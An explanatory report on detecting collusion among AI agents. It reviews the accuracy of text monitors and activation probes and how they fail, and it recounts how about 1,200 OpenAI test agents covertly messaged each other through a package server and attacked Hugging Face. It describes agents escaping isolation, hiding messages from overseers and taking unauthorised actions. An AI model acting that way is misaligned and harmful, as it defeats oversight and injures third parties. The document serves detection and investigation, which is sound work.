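Ghanem's paper labels the figures in its results tables as placeholders, so it contains no measurements. It describes an earlier black-box detector, *Audit the Whisper*, as limited to one family of hidden codes and tested only on agents without tools.

Mohsin and Rahman tested several monitors that read only the public discussion, using 1,000 attempts at collusion before the committee voted and a false-positive rate of 1%. Two trained text classifiers caught 18% and 20% of the attempts, and two language models acting as judges caught 10% and 25%. Better monitors of this kind might not catch many more, because in 57% of the attempts no colluder argued publicly for the group's preferred option before the vote.

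Their best monitor with access to internal states caught 86%, but mostly by detecting that an agent had received the secret instructions. Other methods that use internal states also do worse in harder conditions. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best method Rose and colleagues tested caught only 38% of collusion in scenarios unlike those it had trained on. In a simulated auction in *Beyond the Transcript* (2026), a monitor ranked collusion above normal bidding 99% of the time when all agents ran on the same model, but 85% when the models differed.

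*Colosseum* shows that messages and actions can give conflicting evidence. In its tests, two agents in a cooperative task had a private channel. A language model scored their messages, and a separate measure compared how much reward the pair and the other agents lost through poor choices. Without instructions to collude, the message score rose by at least one point for 2 of 19 models, while the pair gained an advantage over the other agents for 11. The 11 gains are weak evidence, because about half the models would show a gain by chance if the channel had no effect. With instructions to collude, each measure rose for 15 models.

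The correlation between models' gains and their scores from the judge was weakly negative in both tests. Agents sometimes wrote messages planning to collude but then acted normally. Averaging the two measures would hide this, so an investigator should report them separately. *Colosseum* also can't be used to search a market for suspects, because it requires knowing which agents might form the group and how much reward each possible choice would bring.

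Signals can disagree in real cases too. In mid-2026, thousands of agents that called themselves OpenAI models used a small German-language wiki as a message board, in an incident separate from the one at Hugging Face. Murtuza (2026), in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, tested whether edits close together in time tended to come from different agents, and found that they came from the same agent more often than chance would predict. But 4,320 revisions, or 31.6% of those examined, contained language typical of agents relaying information to one another. An investigator who required every signal to agree would have dismissed the case over the timing result. That result is only weak evidence against coordination, because an agent can read a message hours after another wrote it, and reading leaves no edit.

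### Graded conclusions

A single verdict of "coordinated" or "not coordinated" would hide these differences. The following scale combines the methods described so far and is not an established standard.

| Conclusion | Evidence it needs | Response it could justify |
|---|---|---|
| Linked | A common sponsor, shown by a strong identifier or several independent ones, or a match that no known outside factor explains | Preserve the logs, ask the sponsors for records and watch the agents as a group |
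| Exchanging data | A reliable log entry or a planted marker which shows that one agent received another's data | Close an unauthorised channel, tell the owner of the data and check what the recipient did next |
| Acting in concert | Instructions for a joint plan that the agents followed, or a comparison which shows that they adjusted their actions to one another in pursuit of a shared result | If the conduct was unauthorised or harmful, suspend the agents, cancel their bids or refer the case to an authority |

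Agents don't have to pass through the grades in order, since agents carrying out a sponsor's joint plan may never exchange data. Showing that agents acted in concert also doesn't establish that they colluded. *MoltGraph* (2026), a dataset for studying coordinated agents on Moltbook, likewise treats coordination as harmless or hostile depending on the context.

A high probability shouldn't raise a pair to a higher grade unless the investigator has the kind of evidence that grade requires. In the invented example, A and B were graded only as "linked" before the investigator traced the data flow, even when the faulty calculation gave 91%. Proof that B received A's ceiling would raise the grade to "exchanging data", but no higher.

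The probability of collusion helps to decide whether a response is justified. If suspending innocent agents does four times as much harm as suspending colluding agents prevents, suspension is justified only when the probability is above 4 / (4 + 1), or 80%. Preserving logs does much less harm. If preserving them unnecessarily does a fiftieth of the harm that it prevents in a real case, it is justified above about 2%, so the corrected figure of 6% would be enough.

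For a group, the investigator should give each agent's grade and name the other agents it concerns. For the earlier group of four, the investigator would report that D is linked to C and that no evidence connects D with A or B. A market operator who saw only the four agents' names might suspend D for something that A and B did.

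## False findings of coordination

A market with 1,000 agents contains 499,500 pairs. Suppose 20 of those pairs coordinate, and an investigator uses a test that catches 90% of coordinating pairs and has a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The test flags 18 of the coordinating pairs and about 500 of the other 499,480, so fewer than 4% of its flags are correct.

Each agent belongs to 999 pairs, so if those false flags fall at random, an agent that coordinates with nobody still has a 63% chance of appearing in at least one flagged pair. An operator that suspended every flagged agent would stop more than 600 agents, at most 36 of which had coordinated.

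The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 28,000 for half the flags to be right. The investigator can also test fewer pairs. If the 1,000 agents belong to 200 sponsors with five agents each, only 2,000 pairs share a sponsor, and the original test would wrongly flag about two of them. But testing only those pairs would miss every pair that coordinates across sponsors.

### Correcting for many tests

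The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable chance of any false flag by the number of tests. To keep that chance at 5% across 499,500 pairs, the investigator can flag a pair only if its p-value is below about 1 in 10 million. A shuffling test would need around 10 million rearrangements per pair to produce a p-value that small, and the threshold would miss many real but weaker cases.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the average share of flags that are false instead of trying to prevent every false flag. The investigator ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. The limit for each p-value is its rank times the acceptable share of false flags, divided by the number of tests. The investigator finds the largest p-value that is within its limit, then flags that pair and every pair ranked before it. If the acceptable share is 10%, the limit for the 20th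 pair is about 1 in 250,000, or 40 times Bonferroni's. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of dependence, but tests of pairs that share an agent may not meet those conditions.

Neither correction helps when the null model is wrong. If the model assumes random timing, two unrelated agents on matching timers will produce a tiny p-value that stays significant after either correction.

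Retesting the flagged pairs on new data can remove many of the remaining errors. The investigator uses one week's records to find suspicious pairs, settles on a test before looking at the following week's records, and then applies it only to those pairs. Of the 18 real pairs, about 16 would pass again. If the errors in the two weeks were independent, fewer than one of the 500 false pairs would pass, and about 97% of the confirmed flags would be right. But if a lasting common cause produced 50 of the false flags, those pairs would pass again too, and about 24% of the confirmed flags would be right. The second week's data should therefore come from a period when the suspected common cause was absent or different.

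Testing the same pair repeatedly can also produce false findings. If an investigator runs a test with a 5% false-positive rate every day for 100 days, it will almost certainly flag an uncoordinated pair at least once. Rose and colleagues describe a remedy, though they leave large-scale testing of it to future work. The investigator converts each day's p-value into a score by averaging λ × p^(λ − 1) over all values of λ between 0 and 1. A p-value of 0.01 gives a score of 4.5, and a p-value of 0.5 gives 0.64. The investigator keeps a running product of the daily scores and raises an alarm only if it reaches 20.

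This works like a fair betting game. A gambler who starts with one euro and never has favourable odds has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 euros, however long the game lasts. Likewise, an uncoordinated pair has at most a 5% chance of ever triggering the alarm, as long as each day's p-value is valid. The method takes longer to detect real coordination, since two days with p-values of 0.01 give a product just below the threshold of 20. An investigator who watches all 499,500 pairs would need a product of about 10 million to keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%.

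### Causes that agents have in common

Agents with no link between them can resemble each other for reasons that last for weeks, so more data alone won't expose the mistake.

| Common cause | What it makes similar | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | Wording, mistakes and choice of price | Run unconnected copies of the model on the same task |
| A prompt template | Stock phrases and the order of steps | Look at other customers who use the template |
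| Tool defaults | Servers contacted and the delay before a retry | Look at agents with the same tools but a different task |
| A news event | Bids in the minutes after publication | Look at unconnected agents that read the same news |
| An outage | A silence that begins and ends together | Repeat the test without the outage and the period just after it |

Shared schedulers, which can make unrelated agents act within the same second, belong on this list too.

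Different models can also make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025), which found 60% agreement on errors, also reports on individual pairs of models. Two related models from Meta gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong. The figure was 99.87% for two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, so this resemblance may increase as models improve.

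*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found an even higher average on legal questions, where models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model answered correctly for 98.4% of the questions. The same answer from 15 agents should therefore not be counted as 15 independent pieces of evidence.

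Some of this agreement arises because certain wrong answers are tempting to everyone. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, correct for that. They tested 38 models, which form 703 pairs, on ten groups of questions. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how often two wrong answers to the same question match. The expected rate of shared mistakes, among cases where at least one of the two models is wrong, is

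[pA × pB / (pA + pB − pA × pB)] × h

where pA and pB are the two models' error rates and h is how often wrong answers from the other models match.

Suppose models A and B are each wrong 40% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 25% of the cases where at least one is wrong. If two other models, when both are wrong, give the same answer 60% of the time, A and B should give the same wrong answer in 15% of the cases where at least one is wrong. If they actually do so in 32%, the excess is 17 percentage points out of a possible 85, which gives a corrected score of 0.2. A score of 0 means no more agreement than expected, and 1 is the maximum.

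Tieman and Markou also collected the models' replies to 100 open-ended prompts. Every pair's replies were fairly similar in meaning, averaging between 0.61 and 0.84 on a scale with a maximum of 1. But similarity in meaning barely predicted shared mistakes. The average corrected score was 0.141 for the pairs closest in meaning and 0.139 for the pairs furthest apart. A measure based on how well a program could compress two models' replies together, corrected for how often each character occurred, predicted them better. The score fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs by that measure to 0.086 for the least similar. Even the least similar pairs shared more mistakes than expected, so agents from different vendors are not automatically independent.

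*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) uses a different baseline, which preserves each model's habits. This matters because two models that both tend to pick the first option when unsure will often give the same answer. The study compared GPT-4.1 with several Claude models on 46 hard science questions, and all four models failed six of them. It found signs of shared mistakes beyond those habits, but one comparison rested on only 12 shared mistakes and was not statistically significant. In the glove market, agents might similarly prefer round prices, so two agents that both bid 50 euros would be weaker evidence of a link than two that both bid 51.37.

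### Building a comparison group

Published figures on exam questions can't tell an investigator how often purchasing agents will raise their bids together. To find out, the investigator can build a comparison group of agents that have the same model and task but no connection:

1. Record each suspected agent's model version, instructions, tools and task, and the public information it received that morning.
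2. Start fresh copies with the same set-up in separate environments, where they can't share files or see each other's bids.
3. Replay the morning for each copy, with every notice arriving at its original time.
4. Apply the same test to the copies as to the real agents.

Suppose 80% of the copies of an agent raise their bids within a minute of reading that a glove factory will close. If the copies respond independently and the chance is the same every morning, five copies will all raise their bids about 33% of the time. But if all copies raise their bids on half of mornings and 60% do on the other half, the average is still 80%, and five copies will all raise their bids about 54% of the time without coordinating. The investigator should replay several mornings and count how often whole groups match. The number of replays limits the strength of the evidence. If none of 100 comparison groups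 match, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

A market operator that can't see the agents' instructions has to use real customers as a comparison group. These customers should have different sponsors, similar tasks and no known way to exchange data. Tieman and Markou's approach, which uses all the other models as the baseline for each pair, also works here, but widespread collusion raises the baseline and makes each colluding pair look normal.

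The choice of comparison group can also hide the link the investigator is looking for. RealPage supplied rent recommendations to many landlords, and comparing two of its customers with its other customers would have made any alignment through the software look normal. The investigator should also compare the suspects with agents that don't use the shared software.

### Detectors that read internal activity

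An organisation that runs the models itself can examine their activations, the long lists of numbers that a language model computes as it reads and writes. A probe is a small classifier that learns to recognise a property of the model, such as whether an agent is colluding, from these numbers.

Rose and colleagues trained probes on committee discussions in which two of four agents had secret instructions to collude. They gave each agent a score, combined the scores in five different ways, and measured how often a group with colluders ranked above an honest one, where guessing would give 0.5. They also applied the probes, without retraining, to unfamiliar tasks such as code review and stock trading, and to a blackjack game in which one agent passed hidden signals to another. The table gives the range of results across the five methods.

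| Model | Committees | Unfamiliar tasks | Hidden signals in blackjack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 1.00 | 0.48 to 0.88 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.97 to 1.00 | 0.73 to 0.93 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 0.95 to 1.00 | 0.58 to 0.86 | 0.76 to 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.91 to 1.00 | 0.56 to 0.72 | 0.40 to 0.99 |

The method that did best with GPT-OSS on unfamiliar tasks did worst with the other three models. An investigator would have to choose a method before knowing which one suits the case. Trying all five methods and reporting the most suspicious result would be another form of multiple testing.

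The probes' catch rate of 38% on unfamiliar tasks, at a false-positive rate of 1%, is also somewhat uncertain because the design had only 36 honest runs of those tasks. A single false alarm in 36 runs would be a false-positive rate of almost 3%.

Results were weaker still when nobody had told the agents to collude. In one set of experiments, two agents had to review each other's work, but a fault kept them from sending enough information to check it. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent approved the work anyway. The five methods scored between 0.49 and 0.73 at recognising these rounds. A language model that read the agents' explanations found a stated plan to collude in only two of the 229. Rose and colleagues say it is unclear whether the agents colluded on purpose or judged badly, so some cases labelled as collusion may be false findings.

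### Honest agents that look like colluders

Such detectors can learn to recognise secret instructions instead of collusion. Mohsin and Rahman attribute this to how researchers had tested them. Every colluder in those tests had received an instruction to collude, and no honest agent had. Mohsin and Rahman therefore added several honest groups to their own committee experiment:

| Honest group | Resemblance to colluders | Discussions |
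|---|---|---|
| Honest coordinators | They have extra instructions and a private channel, but an honest motive | 600 |
| Refusers | They receive the same instruction to collude and the same invitation, but decline | 300 |
| Open advocates | They have a preference for the colluders' option that they may state openly | 150 |
| Committees under cost pressure | A public note from the chair favours the colluders' option | 150 |

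A further 700 discussions had no special instructions of any kind.

A probe trained by Rose and colleagues' method scored 0.46 at telling colluders from refusers, which is no better than guessing. Mohsin and Rahman also rebuilt AcMAS, a published detector that flags agents whose internal state differs from normal. Their version flagged 88% of colluders, but also 85% of refusers, 76% of honest coordinators and 19% of ordinary agents. An operator that suspended every flagged agent would suspend refusers at almost the same rate as colluders.

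A new probe, trained on data that included refusers, distinguished them from colluders perfectly, but the refusers' prompts contained an extra sentence saying that they had declined. When Mohsin and Rahman removed the instructions and private messages and scored the same public messages again, the result fell from 1.00 to 0.61. Part of the drop may come from giving the probe an unfamiliar kind of input. However, the probe also flagged 59% of groups whose colluders had received the instruction but never acted on it.

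They propose several checks for any detector of this kind:

- Score every attempt before the outcome is known. After the vote, a rule that only looked for votes for the colluders' option scored 0.990. It caught nothing before the vote.
- Include honest agents that received the instruction and refused.
- Remove the instruction from the agent's context and score it again.
- Compare agents that had identical prompts but made different choices.
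- Measure how much of the collusion appears in public before comparing a probe with a monitor that reads only text. Even with labels for every public argument, their best reader caught 5% of attempts at a false-positive rate of 1%.
- Set the threshold using instructions and tasks that the detector has not seen.

In one experiment, Mohsin and Rahman trained the goal of colluding into some agents' weights, so that no prompt mentioned it. Their main probe flagged every group that contained these agents. Its threshold was meant to give 1% false alarms, but it also flagged 21% of groups whose agents had similar training on honest replies and 28% of groups that used the original model.

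To find a signal of the decision itself, the researchers gave agents the same prompt and let them choose whether to collude. A probe trained on these choices still scored 0.73 at telling colluders from refusers without the instruction, but its best version caught only 45% of attempts at a false-positive rate of 1%. Its worst false alarms came from agents that were coordinating honestly. One person wrote all the scenarios, and the models had at most 32 billion parameters, so the figures may differ for other tasks and larger models.

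An alarm from such a probe is a good reason to read the agent's instructions and find out who wrote them, but not to suspend the agent, because the alarm may mean only that somebody tried to recruit it.

### Information exchange and mere similarity

In *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026) try to distinguish agents that exchange information from agents that merely behave alike. They measure how much one agent's internal state reveals about another's, then divide the agents where these links are weakest.

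To test for false findings, Berg and colleagues trained twelve small neural networks in three groups of four. Each network learned on its own to copy a fixed rule assigned to its group, with no messages, shared rewards or shared parameters. Given the same input, networks in the same group chose the same action 98.4% of the time, so two standard clustering programs reported three coalitions that did not exist. When the researchers gave each network its own random input and compared internal states, links within the proposed groups were only 1.01 times as strong as links between them, so the false coalitions disappeared. They came back when the researchers gave all the networks the same input again.

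Separate inputs are a useful precaution, but this experiment is an easy test because nothing makes the states of unconnected networks with independent random inputs depend on each other. In the experiment where the method found real groups, the networks earned rewards for matching but exchanged no messages, and members of a group received the same target as part of their input. That shared target is a common cause that could explain why their internal states matched. Berg and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can't by itself distinguish direct influence from shared inputs, prompts or labels.

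Labels can mislead the method. Berg and colleagues had a language model read sentences about four named people, and treated the model's internal state at each name as an agent. When the text assigned people to one team but described them working with someone from another, the method followed the team labels rather than the described collaboration in all five repetitions.

An investigator who controls what the agents read can run a more direct test. In a simulated market, agent A might see the factory notice at ten o'clock and agent B at ten past. If B still raises its bid at ten, something other than the notice reached it. B may have received a message from A or watched A's bid. If B always waits for its own copy of the notice, the common cause explains the match.

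### Planted evidence

Some false findings are deliberate. A bidder that wants agent B suspended could send it a proposal to rig the auction, and Mohsin and Rahman's results suggest that a probe might flag B even if B refused. But they put the instruction in the agent's system prompt, and a message from a stranger might have a weaker effect. The bidder could also leave a rival's price ceiling on a page that B is likely to open, which would create a genuine log entry of B receiving it. Or it could open several accounts that copy B's bids a few seconds later and visit the same rarely used websites as B, which would make B look like the leader of a group.

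Evidence that an agent coordinated is weaker if rivals could have planted it. Suppose a pattern appears in 90% of cases with coordination and 0.9% of cases without it, so its likelihood ratio is 100. If rivals plant the pattern in another 3% of the cases without coordination, the ratio falls to about 23.

When an agent, B, is suspected of coordinating with other accounts, investigators should ask which evidence somebody could have created without B's cooperation. Anyone can send B a message or copy its bids, but an outsider would find it much harder to make B change its own bids in a way that helps its supposed partners. If the copying accounts always follow B, and B behaves the same when they are absent, the pattern is not evidence that B took part. Investigators should also trace where the other accounts came from, since their sponsor may be the real offender.

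A tamper-evident log preserves planted material along with genuine material, but it can help an innocent agent by showing that the proposal was unsolicited and that the agent declined it. The market's rules should protect agents that report such proposals. If receiving one could lead to suspension, sponsors would have a reason to hide it.

### Wrongful suspension and missed cases

A hospital may run out of gloves if its purchasing agent is wrongly suspended. The suspension also leaves the other bidders with less competition, so a bidder that framed the agent would benefit.

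Missed cases also do harm, usually to people who never learn of it. The sixth hospital in the glove market may lose its supply or pay too much without knowing why. Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Else Is In?* that agents can find partners through public remarks too vague for a monitor to act on.

Rose and colleagues weigh the two kinds of mistake by multiplying the probability of each by the loss it causes and adding the results. In a market where coordination is rare, the investigator also has to multiply by the number of cases. In the earlier example of 1,000 agents, the original test can be compared with a stricter one that catches half of the coordinating pairs and has a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000.

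| Test | Real pairs missed | Uncoordinated pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | About 500 |
| Stricter | 10 | About 5 |

The original test finds eight more real pairs but also raises about 495 more false flags. When the operator suspends every flagged pair, the original test does less harm overall only if missing a real pair is more than about 62 times as harmful as wrongly suspending an uncoordinated one. If a flag leads only to a closer look at the logs, the original test may well be the better choice.

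### Safeguards for the accused

B's hospital can defend itself only if it knows what the operator relied on. The operator should disclose the records, the test, the comparison group, and how many pairs it searched before it found this one. The number of pairs matters because the operator tested 499,500, and about 50 of those would reach a p-value of 1 in 10,000 by chance. The hospital may also know of an innocent explanation that the operator missed, such as a software update that changed when its agent bids.

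Full disclosure could expose other hospitals' bids or teach colluders how to avoid the test. The operator can limit these risks by disclosing only the relevant log entries, with inclusion proofs that they belong to the original log. It can show the rest, including any planted markers, to an independent reviewer who answers the hospital's questions about them.

In urgent cases, the operator may have to act before the hospital replies. It can then choose an easily reversible measure, such as requiring a person to approve each of the agent's bids, and set it to end on a fixed date unless new evidence supports it. An automatic rule that suspends agents whenever their prices rise together has none of these protections.

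Someone who neither built nor ran the detector should decide the appeal. The hospital should be able to submit its own agent's logs and have the events replayed without the suspect message. The deadline should depend on how soon the harm would occur, since a ruling next month would come too late for a hospital with two days' supply of gloves. If the appeal succeeds, the operator should restore the agent, remove the false link from its records, and reconsider every other agent flagged because of that link.

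Successful appeals also give the operator some information about its errors, but not the false-positive rate, because some innocent sponsors won't appeal and some guilty ones will win. Reviewing a random sample of flags would give a more reliable estimate of the share that are wrong. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged pairs would hardly ever find a missed case, because the original test misses only two among nearly half a million pairs. To measure how much the detector misses, the operator can run test agents that coordinate on purpose in a simulated market and count how many it catches.

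## How coordination was missed and then established in the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI ran all the agents that attacked Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets, and kept records of what they did. Unlike the operator of a shared market, it could examine the inner workings of every agent. Even so, it did not connect them to the attack until 20 July 2026, about ten weeks after one agent first left a note for others.

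Nearly all of the attacking agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. The agents downloaded the software packages they needed from an internal server running Artifactory. Until early July, they all used the same credential, which let each agent save files on the server that the others could read. They could therefore leave each other messages without breaking into anything.

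### The signals from May to July

In a technical report of 26 August, OpenAI gives the following sequence.

| Date | Signal | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | During training, an agent left a note on the server asking others for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own. | It describes no response. |
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. | It describes no response. |
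| 27 June | A security tool reported a scan of the research network. | Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the server as an improvised message board. On-call staff advised that the test could continue. |
| 4–5 July | Heavy traffic from agents made the server unavailable. | Responders found unauthorised accounts and software on the server, took it offline and replaced it on 6 July. |
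| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion. | The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. |
| 19 July | A security tool reported unusual requests linked to the server's access rights. | Responders traced them to ExploitGym and began to stop the test. |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials turned up among files that agents had stored outside OpenAI. | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, and the two companies compared their evidence. |

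The attack took place between 11 and 13 July, after OpenAI had replaced the server and before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. OpenAI later found further traces in its records. An agent first wrote a file of its own to the server on 20 April, and the first confirmed two-way exchange on a second server took place on 17 June.

### Why the early signals led nowhere

The responders had already found the channel on 27 June, two weeks before the attack. That was enough to justify closing the channel, but the on-call staff let the test continue, and OpenAI does not give their reasons. The alert was about a network scan, and a test of hacking ability is an obvious source of scans, so tracing the scan to ExploitGym may have seemed a sufficient explanation.

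OpenAI says that when the server failed a week later, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand what the messages meant. The outage was weak evidence of coordination, since many agents downloading packages independently can also overload a server. The unauthorised accounts were more alarming, but they looked like an ordinary break-in, and responders treated them as one. They removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the routes that agents had exploited and started a fresh server, which erased the old messages.

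OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July. By the next day agents were leaving messages again, this time in the names of folders. According to METR, this required no more access than an agent needs to install a package. OpenAI says the agents that left these messages had trained while the earlier message board existed. Replacing the server deleted the old messages but did not change what the model had learned.

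Contact between agents in ExploitGym may have been harder to notice because agents routinely message each other in many other settings. OpenAI trains its models to divide work among several agents through an official messaging tool. In ExploitGym, agents were supposed to have no contact with each other, so even one message meant that the isolation had failed.

Counting messages would not have been a good way to detect the problem during training either. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the main model, it found the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed about level, but the more serious kind, such as passing on data agents were not meant to share, had risen sharply.

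At the time, OpenAI monitored agents' reasoning mainly when its own staff used them for coding, and less in training and tests. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made this estimate in hindsight about its own system, and METR did not assess OpenAI's safeguards.

California has since sued OpenAI. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese newspaper article relaying NBC News, reports that the state accuses OpenAI of ignoring warning signs. The complaint also says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but made only 27 of these cases public. The article does not say how many of the cases involved agents communicating with each other. If several did, OpenAI had more early evidence than its timeline shows.

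### How two investigations became one

After the alert of 19 July, responders found that agents had been storing files in an account at an outside storage service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. Among those files were Hugging Face credentials. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, three things matched:

- Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to its own intrusion.
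- The name of OpenAI's package server appeared in Hugging Face's investigation.
- The same account at Organization 1 appeared there too.

The credentials alone left some doubt, because agents had found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, where an unrelated thief could also have found them. OpenAI does not say whether the two that matched came from that dataset or from inside Hugging Face's systems. The match would have been much stronger evidence if they came from inside. The outside account left similar doubt, because it belonged to a customer of Organization 1 whose login details had leaked onto the internet.

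The server's name was more specific. An unrelated attacker would have had little reason to use the name of an internal OpenAI server, though someone who knew the name could have planted it. All three would be very unlikely to match if the companies were investigating different attackers.

The match showed that the intrusion involved agents from OpenAI's test environment, but not how many took part or whether they had worked together. Hugging Face could have faced one very active agent, or hundreds that never communicated.

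The companies might have linked the cases three days earlier, when they were in touch on 17 July. OpenAI was asking about its own data then, and does not mention the companies comparing technical evidence. If Hugging Face had already noticed the server's name, sharing it could have revealed the connection, but OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face first noticed it.

### Finding the participants

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents, so METR and Redwood Research first had to find the relevant ones. They began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems.

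To check whether this set was complete, METR picked random messages from the board and looked for their authors in the set. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, but METR found the authors for only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. OpenAI then repeated the check with about 300 messages and estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity, so searching for known steps of the attack had missed most of the agents' contributions.

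OpenAI next searched the ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July for the main board's address followed by "zz". The board was a list of folder names in one part of the package server. Agents began their messages with "zz", probably because their usual tool listed folders in reverse alphabetical order, which put those messages first. The search found 1,074 agents running on an internal research model and 122 running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public. The total of 1,196 is in line with METR's figure of about 1,200 participants.

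The prefix mattered because only 1.2 million of the about 20 million entries in the same part of the server began with "zz". Most of the others came from agents trying to reach outside addresses or cheat in other ways, and did not look like messages. A search for the address alone would probably have counted some of those agents as participants. Even with the prefix, the search could match an agent that read the board but never wrote to it.

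METR applied the same test to a sample of 100 messages from the larger set. For 93 of them, an AI analyst found the exact action that posted the message. For another six, it identified the likely author but not the action, for instance because the transcript ended too early. It could not trace the remaining message. METR concluded that the agents it had found were responsible for well over 95% of activity on the board, although one untraced message in a sample of 100 is also consistent with a true share of about 95%.

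This check measures the share of messages, not the share of agents. If 100 agents were missing and each had posted once, they would account for less than 0.2% of the board's roughly 63,000 ordinary messages, and the sample would probably contain none of their posts.

Agents chose their own names on the board, and nothing stopped one from posting under another's. On 13 July an agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another, and agents soon began to sign messages cryptographically. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published keys and signed 429 messages. METR was at first unsure whether each name belonged to one agent. With the larger set, it could usually trace a message to its author's transcript, and it found that names were mostly reliable.

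METR counted about 700 attackers by having GPT-5.6 Sol read all the transcripts and flag agents that attacked Hugging Face or clearly helped the attack, for instance by searching the internet for its users' credentials. The count therefore includes agents with very different roles, and METR does not give an error rate for it. In November, Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) still reported METR's estimates of 1,200 and 700.

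### Evidence that the agents acted in concert

METR found better evidence of coordination in the tasks that agents gave each other than in their use of the same board, which does not prove that they adjusted their actions to one another. One coordinating agent sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 transcripts, nine agents had received work that originated with it, sometimes through other agents. Because the sample was small, the true share could be from about 15% to 50%.

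Agents also changed their plans in response to messages. One considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It asked on the board for consent or a veto, another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first agent dropped the idea. This influence is close to the causal link that Rose and colleagues require.

Some agents tried experiments that could end their own run in order to learn something useful to the others, a risk that made little sense for an agent working alone. This behaviour resembles the plus factors that US courts look for in cartel cases. It is weaker evidence of coordination in some instances, because several of these agents believed they had already spoiled their own chances of passing and had little to lose.

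The spread of personal mailboxes shows how transcripts can reveal whether agents copied an idea or had it independently. On 9 July an agent created a folder as its personal mailbox, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent did the same because the main list had grown too long, and METR believes that it had the idea independently. About eight hours after that, a third mailbox appeared. Within minutes another agent had looked at it, reasoned that the arrangement was useful and copied it. The folder names alone would suggest that the idea had spread from the first mailbox to all the others.

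The assignments, the veto and the shared work on the attack together meet the standard for acting in concert. The agents had no authority to communicate or to enter Hugging Face's systems, so this was also collusion. That conclusion applies to the group and to the agents whose part METR traced, but the evidence does not establish that each of the 700 agents followed a common plan.

### Limits on scope and independence

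METR's agreement with OpenAI covered 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The agreement did not cover the May notes, the activity that triggered the 19 July alert, or OpenAI's investigation. The account of missed warnings therefore relies on OpenAI's statements. METR also did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. It allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrased others. METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions. METR stands by its findings, but admits that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators affected some decisions about drafting and redactions.

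A further weakness is that GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of the reading, was also the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The model also made plain mistakes, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart. METR noticed no deliberate lies but was not confident that it would have caught them.

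People could not have read so many long transcripts in six days. They could have given a sample to a model from another company and checked both models against cases that a person had already classified. This could have let them estimate how many of the 700 were wrongly counted, though it would not have removed errors that the two models share.

The gaps and falsified entries in the transcripts affect these counts less than they affect the fine detail. The transcripts also did not record when each action happened, so METR estimated the times from moments when an agent had seen a clock. In a test on about 139,000 known times, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours off. The estimates are good enough to show how activity changed from hour to hour, but not to test whether two agents acted within five seconds of each other.

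### What each signal was worth

| Signal | Whom it applied to | What it contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Common sponsor | All the agents | It could not separate participants from the rest. |
| Use of the package server | Any agent that installed packages | It showed that contact was possible. |
| An unsolvable task | Agents on about 22% of tasks | It helped to explain why agents looked for help. |
| Messages in the board's folder | About 1,200 agents | They identified the agents that had used the board. |
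| A sudden change in activity | Most agents on the board on 11 July | It showed when agents turned to the attack, but not why. |
| A message that an agent read and acted on | Agents whose messages METR traced | It showed that one agent had influenced another. |

OpenAI sponsored every agent in the test, including tens of thousands that did not take part. For an investigator inside OpenAI, a common sponsor therefore had a likelihood ratio of 1 and was no help in identifying the agents that took part. Evidence that pointed to OpenAI was extremely useful to Hugging Face, because it deals with users from all over the world. How useful a fact is depends on the population an investigator starts with.

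Investigators could not separate the agents by their use of the shared server either, but they could by their use of the folder on it. If all 20,000 agents had used the server and 1,200 of them had used the folder, the rarity weight ln(N/n) would be 0 for the server and about 2.8 for the folder. An investigator who recorded only which servers each agent contacted would have missed this difference.

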